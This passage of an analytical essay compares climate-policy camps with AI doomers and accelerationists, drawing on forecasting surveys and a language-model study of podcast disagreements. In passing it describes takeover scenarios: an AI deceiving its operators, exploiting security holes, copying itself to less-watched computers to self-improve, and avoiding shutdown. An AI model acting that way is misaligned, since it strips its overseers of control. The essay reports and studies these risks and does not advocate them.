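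They made the comparison in two ways. The first was simply in degrees per decade. But a modeller who understands the climate perfectly can still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much coal and oil people will burn. The second comparison therefore divides the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. For carbon dioxide, the forcing in watts per square metre is

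ΔF = 5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the start and *C* the concentration later. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7. Multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives the warming that a doubling would imply, whatever people actually emitted.

A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some documents projected several emission scenarios, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table once. By that count, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were therefore accurate, depending on the count. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matches what academic and government scientists projected in the same period. Of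 the six projections that failed the first test, two overestimated warming and four underestimated it.

Supran and Oreskes have both testified about the fossil-fuel industry before legislators and contributed expert input to lawsuits against it, so a reader might discount what they say about its motives. But the documents are public, and climate scientists had already used the same tests on academic models.

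In public, ExxonMobil's executives cast doubt on climate science. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the science did not allow reasonable predictions or justify drastic measures. In 2005 he talked on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Exxon's scientists and academics agreed on the rate of warming to within a few hundredths of a degree per decade, a far more exact forecast than the one doomers share with accelerationists. They also used the same kind of model and wrote papers together. By Denzau and North's standard, they had a common picture of how the climate works. Yet Exxon opposed the policies that most climate scientists thought were needed, given that picture.

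People who expected warming did not form one camp even in the late 1970s, when the forecast had enormous implications and was unfamiliar to most of the public. Doctorow might answer that warming is an ordinary belief and AGI an "extremely weird" one, but warming was a less ordinary belief when Exxon's scientists first projected it. They also correctly predicted that nobody would be able to detect the human contribution until about 2000, give or take five years.

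The Exxon case has two weaknesses as a comparison. Scientists made the forecasts but executives set the policy, and the scientists may have had much the same politics as their academic co-authors. ExxonMobil also publicly cast doubt on the forecasts, whereas accelerationists advertise theirs. A closer match would be someone who openly accepts that fossil fuels warm the planet and wants people to burn more of them.

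### Accepting warming and wanting more fossil fuel

One such person is Alex Epstein, an American libertarian writer who made his case at length in the 2022 book *Fossil Future*. According to a review in Energy Regulation Quarterly, Epstein does not deny that carbon emissions contribute to warming, but argues that the benefits of fossil fuels far outweigh any environmental drawbacks. In an earlier book, quoted by Econlib, he writes "There is a greenhouse effect" and adds that it is logarithmic. This is correct, and the formula above gives the same relationship. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide traps as much extra heat as going from 560 to 1,120.

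Epstein disagrees with most climate scientists about what the warming will do. EnergyNow (2022) lists among the book's conclusions that warming will occur mostly in colder places, seasons and times of day, and that nobody has established that the harms of rising carbon dioxide outweigh its benefits. According to a friendly review in MasterResource, his main evidence is that deaths from climate-related disasters fell 98% over the past century, while the planet warmed by most of the 1°C he acknowledges. He attributes this fall to "climate mastery", which he defines in *Discussing Fossil Future with students from the John Locke Institute* as our ability to neutralise climate danger.

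The fall in deaths is a good reason to think that wealth protects people. But it is weak evidence about the weather, because people can get better at surviving storms while the storms get worse. It also doesn't show how well the same protection would work after two or three degrees of warming.

Epstein's program follows from his optimism. His publisher, Penguin Random House, summarises it as using more fossil fuels, getting better at climate mastery, and adopting "energy freedom" policies that let nuclear power and other promising alternatives develop. According to the publisher, he thinks the experts get things wrong because they hold "anti-human values". So Epstein himself thinks he and the experts disagree about values as well as facts.

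Epstein's critics don't treat him as a dissenting member of the scientists' camp either. In Slate, *This New Style of Climate Denial* (Pahwa, 2022) called his thesis "the next big thing in climate denial". Older deniers think that the planet isn't warming or that people aren't the cause. Epstein rejects both claims, but Pahwa still groups him with them because Epstein wants the same freedom for oil, gas and coal. Classifying people by their forecasts would put Epstein with the scientists. If we instead classified AI camps the way Pahwa classifies fossil-fuel advocates, Verdon would belong with an investor who thinks AGI is hype but also wants no regulation, and Yudkowsky would be in a different camp.

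Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former fossil-fuel executive, takes a position like Epstein's. "Climate change is real, and it deserves attention," he wrote in a 2025 foreword that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes. He called global energy poverty, the lack of affordable energy in poor countries, a greater threat to humanity.

### The Energy Department's report and the scientists' answer

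Wright was introducing a review of climate science that his department published in July 2025. He had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five have long worked on climate and doubt the mainstream view of the dangers of climate change. Travis Fisher, who coordinated their work, recalls in *Why I Helped Organize the Department of Energy's Climate Report* that he expected it to expose truths that went against the idea of climate change as an existential threat.

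The five authors accept that carbon dioxide causes warming. According to the summary on the Department of Energy's *Climate* (2025) page, they concluded that this warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good, and that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. The last argument resembles the claim that a pause in American AI research would only let China catch up.

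*How a major DOE report hides the whole truth on climate change* (Waldman, 2025) describes the report as part of an effort by Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, to give up the agency's authority over climate pollution from power plants, cars and industry. So a government can accept that emissions warm the planet while trying to abolish the rules that limit them.

More than 85 scientists spent the month-long comment period writing a reply of over 400 pages. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, summarise it. They had no quarrel with the claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They disputed nearly everything that the five authors inferred from there:

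- **How much warming.** Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel puts it at 2.5 to 4.0°C, and Dessler and Kopp accuse the report's authors of picking out evidence for a low value.
- **Hurricanes.** Both sides find no trend in the number that reach the American coast. Dessler and Kopp reply that scientists never expected one, and that hurricanes are getting stronger and wetter and causing worse floods as the sea rises.
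- **Sea level.** The report's authors saw "no obvious acceleration". Dessler and Kopp answer that the sea rose 0.08 inches a year in 1992 and 0.18 inches a year in 2024.
- **Crops.** Both sides agree that extra carbon dioxide by itself helps plants grow. Dessler and Kopp expect heat, drought and shifting weather to cost more than the extra growth is worth.
- **Deaths.** Both sides agree that cold now kills more Americans than heat. Dessler and Kopp expect heat to matter more and more as temperatures rise.

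On hurricanes, crops and deaths, the two sides accept the same fact but disagree about which other facts matter. Their last disagreement, over economic cost, is about how to treat unlikely disasters. Dessler and Kopp object that the five authors consider only outcomes that are better than most analysts expect, and that the same reasoning would argue against buying insurance or keeping an army in peacetime. Better measurements would not settle this objection, because it is about prudence.

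The two sides also disagree about how much of the report is in dispute. *Wright defends Trump administration's climate change report* (Colman, 2025) reports Wright's claim that it contained only one disputed fact, which is hard to reconcile with 400 pages of objections. Curry complained on her blog of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and said they had offered very little serious criticism. Koonin was more welcoming, telling The Japan Times (2025) that he hadn't yet read the reply in detail but that it looked like exactly the kind of discussion he had hoped to provoke.

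Accepting that warming is real also doesn't commit anyone to the rest of climate science. Wright has said that climate change is not making extreme weather more common or more intense, and Bloomberg Government's *Chris Wright Touts Energy Department Report's Misleading Claims* (2025) quotes the Stanford climate scientist Noah Diffenbaugh on the large body of research that shows the opposite. John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, told Michigan Public (2025) that the Energy Department report's message was that climate change is "no big deal, therefore we shouldn't act". That message combines a forecast that warming will do little harm with a policy of not acting on it.

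A forecast of climate disaster is a chain of forecasts. People will emit a certain amount, which will cause a certain warming, which will change the weather and the seas, which will hurt people to some extent after they have done what they can to adapt. Epstein, Wright and the scientists agree about the early links and disagree about the later ones. The forecast of an AI disaster is also a chain. Machines will match people, then surpass them, then escape their control, and then kill or disempower them. Accelerationists accept the early links and reject the later ones, so they differ from doomers about P(doom), the probability of catastrophe, much as Epstein differs from climate scientists about damage. Epstein's climate mastery and the accelerationist's faith that many competing AIs will keep one another in check are both reasons to think that people can manage a change that their opponents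 also expect.

### What they share, layer by layer

The table separates the layers of the climate dispute. The first column describes the scientists who wrote the reply.

| | Scientists | Epstein | Wright and the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: warming | Emissions warm the planet | The same | The same |
| Forecast: damage | A net harm that grows with every ton | Smaller than the benefits of fossil fuels | Less than people commonly believe |
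| Values | Human welfare, which depends on healthy ecosystems; insurance against bad outcomes | Human flourishing, against "anti-impact" thinking | Affordable energy for the poor first |
| Program | Cut emissions and adapt | Burn more fossil fuel and adapt | Avoid aggressive cuts |
| Institutions | Regulators who rely on large, openly reviewed assessments | Producers free to develop any kind of energy | A small panel that the energy secretary picks |

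Only the first row is the same in every column. The scientists' column also makes them look more uniform than they are. They surely vote in different ways, and most of their comments concern evidence and procedure. The closest they come to a program is Dessler and Kopp's statement that every effort to cut emissions brings some benefit. An environmental campaigner, who takes the scientists' forecast and adds demands, would be a closer counterpart to a doomer.

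The last row shows a dispute about who should certify the facts. Wright wanted five people whose judgment he trusted, while Dessler and Kopp want assessments with hundreds of authors and several rounds of review. They complain that the five worked in secret and without the balance of views that the law requires of federal advisory committees. Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the UN panel's 2021 volume on the physical science.

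The values in the table are closer than either side would admit, since all three columns mention human welfare, but agreement that general is easy to reach. Epstein counts the benefits of energy and accuses the experts of ignoring them, while Dessler and Kopp count pollinators, fisheries and people who cannot afford air conditioning. The same caution applies when doomers and accelerationists both say they want humanity to flourish, although Torres's evidence is about a much more specific hope.

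Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax might still put everybody in the table in one camp, and see Epstein and Dessler as two believers in the same fantasy who disagree about how bad it will be. Doctorow sees doomers and accelerationists this way because he doesn't believe in superintelligence. In both cases, the two sides look close because the observer rejects the one thing they share, which makes it seem like the most important thing about them.

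### Oil companies and Greenpeace at the same party

Doomers themselves have used the climate comparison to make sense of their closeness to the AI companies. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist writer Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety worked like this, since people who feared that AI could end the world were friends with the people building it, and had founded or funded several of the leading companies.

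Alexander's explanation was mostly tactical. A campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the companies capable of shame most, which then meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to less careful rivals. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using hypothetical dates. The companies also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. And if AI researchers came to see the safety movement as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, the movement would struggle to recruit them.

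If Alexander is right, the closeness is an alliance, and allies needn't share a doctrine. He calls himself a sort of libertarian, yet he was willing to accept heavy regulation if it would slow AI down, and he considered a coalition with trade unions, privacy advocates and campaigners for fair algorithms. But tactics don't explain everything in his account, since people who founded AI companies for the sake of safety must have thought a superintelligence in the right hands was worth building.

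*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, published by AI Impacts (a research project on the future of AI), took up the comparison and gave the explanation Alexander had left out. It argued that safety researchers are philosophically much closer to the people who build AI than environmentalists are to oil companies. Both AI groups believe that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be.

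According to AI Impacts, outsiders can reasonably reject this belief at any of four points. They can doubt that humanity should have long-term goals, that the goals should be utopian, that the obstacles are mainly technological rather than social, or that AGI is the best way to overcome them. The equivalent belief about energy is that society should soon have abundant energy and that fossil fuels are the most useful way to get it. AI Impacts sorted environmentalists into three types by their attitude to this belief about energy.

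1. Degrowth environmentalists reject the goal of abundant energy and want less economic activity.
2. Alternative-energy environmentalists accept the goal but want the energy to come from renewables, nuclear power or newer technologies such as fusion. AI Impacts thought them the most influential type.
3. Clean-fossil-fuel environmentalists accept that fossil fuels will stay important and try to make them less harmful, for example with safer pipelines, scrubbers that take the sulphur out of coal smoke, and carbon capture.

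AI Impacts thought it fair to count only the clean-fossil-fuel environmentalists as part of a fossil-fuel community. It would be no surprise if one of them worked on pipeline safety and then founded a fracking company. AI safety researchers are like them because they see AI as the most important thing about the future and regularly join or start AI companies. AI Impacts wanted more people like the alternative-energy environmentalists, who would pursue long life, abundant energy or space settlement directly and would not accept that AGI is inevitable.

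The readers who replied mostly argued about degrowth. AI Impacts had doubted that degrowth supporters recognise how much suffering their policy implies, and one reader objected that degrowth researchers are well aware of the issue. Another reader, who regards AGI as a trap, thought that degrowth would now kill billions of people who depend on fossil energy, but that we could still give up AI because hardly anyone depends on it in that way yet. Neither reply affects the main claim, which rests only on the fact that most environmentalists don't want a future that runs on fossil fuels.

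Another problem with the claim is that AI Impacts offers no survey of what safety researchers want, and its own writers are counterexamples. At the end of the post, its author answers the four questions and says no to the one on AGI. A 2023 essay on the AI Impacts blog recommends hoping for gradual improvements without AGI and calls such a future "normal". But the claim fits some leading doomers well. The post refers readers to a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at his institute. The essay's title calls superintelligent AI necessary for an amazing future.

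The clean-fossil-fuel label also fits safety staff at AI companies better than it fits doomers like Yudkowsky. An environmentalist who works on pipeline safety wants the pipeline built now, whereas Yudkowsky wants the law to stop anyone from building AGI. His counterpart in energy politics would believe that oil will one day power a paradise, but would want every well on Earth capped until engineers can drill without any risk of ending the world. Climate politics has no such movement, so none of the three types describes him, though he shares a strict environmentalist's policy goals and an oil engineer's long-term hopes for the technology.

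### What the climate comparison can settle

Exxon, Epstein and Wright are three clear exceptions to the rule that a shared forecast makes a shared ideology, and one would be enough to refute it. A critic who wants to keep the conclusion needs more than the forecast to support it.

The comparison cannot show that doomers and accelerationists share only a forecast. Epstein and Dessler agree that warming is real and share a few general sentiments about human welfare. If doomers and accelerationists share a forecast and also want the same posthuman civilisation, they are not like Epstein and Dessler, and AI Impacts was right to use the comparison to show how unusually close the two AI groups are. The comparison therefore answers White's and Doctorow's arguments but not Torres's.

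Forecasts of warming and of AGI also rest on different kinds of evidence. Dessler and Kopp describe basic climate science as the product of two centuries of research. Physicists can calculate how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, and Supran and colleagues could check a projection from the early 1980s against almost four decades of thermometer readings. Nobody has an equally well-established equation for converting computing power into general intelligence. AGI forecasters extend trends in test scores, computing power and investment, and have to judge how long those trends will last. They also have to predict whether people will keep trying to build AGI, which depends partly on how many people believe the forecast.

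Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, with 2,778 respondents in 2023. In earlier rounds, their answers changed with seemingly unimportant changes in wording, so she now asks the same question in several ways and reports how much the answers vary. The 2023 AI Impacts essay said that AGI "might not even be possible", which no informed person could have written about global warming that year. AI has advanced quickly since then, and forecasts that extrapolate from its progress now look much more reliable than they did, but they are still extrapolations.

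This difference partly supports the critics. The evidence for warming is so strong that almost anyone who studies it is convinced, so accepting it reveals little about a person. When evidence is thinner, temperament and friends have more influence on who is convinced. Someone who expected AGI soon in 2010 had probably spent time among transhumanists, and a critic could reasonably guess that he shared some of their other ideas. But that guess would be based on who tended to hold the forecast, not on its content. In the same way, a man who spoke fluent Latin a hundred years ago was quite likely to be a Catholic priest, though Latin grammar was not part of Catholic doctrine.

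## Do doomers and accelerationists make the same forecasts?

White and Doctorow treat belief in AGI as one belief that both camps hold. It contains at least five forecasts, and people can accept some of them and reject the others:

1. Capability: whether AI will match people at most intellectual tasks and then go far beyond them.
2. Timing: when it will do so.
3. Takeoff: how fast it will get from AGI to superintelligence.
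4. Control: whether people will be able to direct or stop it.
5. Society: what it will do to jobs, power and the way people live.

Doomers and accelerationists agree most about capability. Accelerationists disagree with one another about timing and takeoff at least as much as they disagree with doomers. The two camps disagree almost completely about control, and this explains much of their disagreement about society.

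### Capability and timing

Expecting AGI is now common among people who study AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, including superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. For a round that ended in May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with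 a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

Such dates have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median forecast in Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in the paper published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers were learning from progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2026 panel's date of 2050 is 24 years ahead, which fits that habit. But 2061 was 45 years away when Grace first asked, so the habit can't explain all the forecasts.

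Some accelerationists reject the capability forecast. Martin Casado, who opposes AI regulation, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the podcaster Liron Shapira reviews a 2024 interview with Casado. Casado regarded AI as statistical models and simulations, and he expected only incremental progress. As far as Shapira could tell, Casado thought superintelligence was impossible because simulating even pieces of the universe takes too much computation. Shapira is a doomer and may not be the fairest judge, but he plays long extracts from the interview. Casado and Verdon both want governments to leave AI companies alone, but Casado does not share Verdon's expectation that machine intelligence will spread to the stars.

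### Takeoff

In August 2025 the technology investor David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that the doomers had been wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted it with an endorsement by the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the leading models instead had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept leapfrogging one another, and that models were specialising rather than becoming all-knowing. He also called AGI and apocalyptic predictions of job loss "overhyped".

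Sacks's evidence counts against a takeoff in which a single company's model improves so fast that nobody can catch up. It is weak evidence against a takeoff that several companies go through at about the same time, since they could keep overtaking one another throughout. Sacks also acknowledged that the situation could change. Whether or not he was right, he opposed doomers by denying their forecast. The argument from shared forecasts assumes that both camps accept the same forecast, so it doesn't apply to him.

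The debate about takeoff is now mostly about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to start one. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems do the research, that they need six months to double the efficiency of AI software, and that each doubling lets them work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months and the third takes 3.4 months. Progress would keep speeding up until the systems reached some physical limit, within two years of the start. Researchers call this a "software-only singularity", because it needs no extra chips. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 months and progress slows down.

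Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the main arguments as of November 2026. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short chunks of research, that returns to research diminish, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since found evidence against Naam's last point. After three months inside Anthropic, it reported that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the previous year's rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This doesn't refute the economists, since research can get both faster and harder for a while before one effect outweighs the other.

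The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast that autumn. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will then match the best experts in every field by 2030.

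Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI systems prove things well but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters much less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies want recipes that work and can find them by trying an enormous number of combinations of known ideas. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

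Two weeks after announcing his change of mind, Patel hosted a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably lose control of their systems within a few years unless they slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they differed mainly over the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

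Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he thought they would. Both thought 20% was high enough that the world needs a plan. A year earlier, Sacks and the doomers had disagreed about whether to take a rapid takeoff seriously at all.

The people most worried about AI don't share one forecast either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives somewhat less than even odds to full automation of AI research in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting to the latest evidence. In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

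### Control

Christiano also thinks that if the companies press ahead as fast as they can, there is a 50% chance of disaster. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments optimistically on AI, puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed Narayanan in November 2026 and found that they agreed about how fast AI is advancing. Narayanan expects AI to be improving itself within a year and says it may already be smarter than any individual human. But he doubts that self-improvement will be as powerful as doomers suppose. He also thinks markets will stop any one system from taking over, because many players are involved and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Narayanan is at most a former accelerationist, since he used to have "e/acc" in his profile but decided the movement wasn't for him. His reasoning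 is still close to the accelerationist argument that many competing AIs will keep one another in check.

Doomers are no longer the only people who expect that humans could lose control of AI. After a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he thinks a good outcome is possible only if the industry leaves its default path. Wang runs one of the largest efforts to build superintelligence, but his forecast about control is closer to Christiano's than to Narayanan's.

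### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute studied how people can agree about AI's capabilities and disagree about catastrophe. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 people "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "sceptical". The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The results appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

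Nine of the study's 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, and the other two were domain experts. They doubted that AI would end the world, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't choose them for wanting AI to go faster. One protested that he or she was also concerned about the risk, and another considered a 1% risk high. The sceptics can show what divides people over the danger, but they don't represent accelerationists.

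Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, online argument and video calls, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities and the median concerned participant spent 31.

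The debate caused little of even this small shift. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Yet the groups almost exactly agreed that powerful AI was coming. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group's median probability of it by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%. If only powerful AI can cause an existential catastrophe, then

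P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

The second factor is 0.20 / 0.88, or about 23%, for the concerned group, and 0.0012 / 0.90, or about 0.13%, for the sceptics. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large for this to matter. If the sceptics had used the concerned group's 88% instead of their own 90%, their risk estimate would still have been about 0.12%. The forecast that White and Doctorow find striking has almost no effect on whether someone expects doom.

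The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about what comes after powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

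These disagreements came from different ways of reasoning about the future. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. An earlier tournament run by the institute showed the same split. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, though both put the chance of powerful AI at around 90%.

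The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups' forecasts closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable was 40% according to the concerned group and 30% according to the sceptics. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

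More recent forecasts also link the danger to the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by then. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. Verdon and Narayanan expect rapid progress but put the risk at about zero, so they reject this connection.

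### Society

Doomers and accelerationists agree that AI will have enormous effects but disagree about whether those effects will be good. The agreement is the critics' strongest reason to see a common outlook. Doomers commonly expect great wealth and long lives if people keep control of superintelligence, and accelerationists expect much the same whether or not they do.

Expecting enormous effects doesn't separate the two camps from everyone else either. The institute's panel rates technologies on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Experts gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least 8 by 2040. Among people who had also answered the question nine months earlier, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

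The panel's experts were both more hopeful and more worried than the public. Of the experts, 57.5% thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet the median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%. People who believe a technology is powerful can more easily imagine both benefits and disasters, so we can't infer from someone's expectation of large effects whether they are a doomer, an accelerationist or neither.

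Sacks differs from both camps here. He expects people to keep setting goals for AI, prompting it and checking its output, so he doesn't foresee mass unemployment. The dystopia he considers most likely is an alliance of corporate and state power that uses AI for censorship and control.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Rosenberg and colleagues needed opponents who were willing to spend weeks arguing. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead used language models to break down what people had already said in public. They analyzed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with AI researchers and technology executives.

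The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then listed each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises that led to each one. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions, and evaluations (judgments of what is good or bad). Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk, of which the models classed 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

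Pairing each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after excluding the 40 in which both came from the same person. The models judged that a single speaker could not hold both conclusions in 7,526 of these pairs (82%), compared with 37% of opposed pairs about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. This suggests that people who disagree about existential risk usually hold incompatible views.

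The models then looked for premises that clashed. They called a clash a "root" if settling another clash would not resolve it. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that catastrophic risks are overstated, while fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told him that nobody can control a superintelligence forever. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, three of them roots. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as it does, and Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun thinks good AIs could defeat rogue ones, but Yampolskiy thinks we may not recover from the first failure. They also disagree about whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second try. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

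The table breaks down the roots by type for all contradictory pairs about existential risk in which the models could find a clash. If opponents were equally likely to clash over any premise, the last two columns would match. The small remainder of the roots are definitions.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good AIs can be turned against rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
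| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | AI systems are training on computers connected to the internet (Yudkowsky) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. Guests cite current facts heavily but disagree about them about half as often as that use would suggest, and they disagree about evaluations somewhat less often than expected. Causes, forecasts and facts all belong to the first of the four layers, which therefore contains about 85% of the root disagreements. Moral disagreements may make up less than 11%, because Koçak and colleagues counted disputes about what is good evidence as evaluative. Andreessen's premise in the table, for example, is a rule about proof.

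The study's closest comparison of an accelerationist with a doomer is between Andreessen and Yudkowsky. It found that their disagreement about whether AI will kill everyone depends on two earlier disputes. The first is about whether predictions of extinction are testable. Andreessen argues that they are not, while Yudkowsky describes a specific moment at which a system becomes able to deceive the people who run it. The second is about whether the doomers contradict themselves. Andreessen thinks they do, because they imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world and stupid enough to follow a silly rule blindly. Yudkowsky describes an escape that involves no such stupidity, in which an AI finds security holes, copies itself to a less closely watched computer and improves itself there.

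Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the chains of premises that the models extracted from 30 summaries. In the June 2026 version, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found anything invented. In an earlier version, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. But the students checked only the extraction. For the later steps, in which the models decide which premises clash and why, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another.

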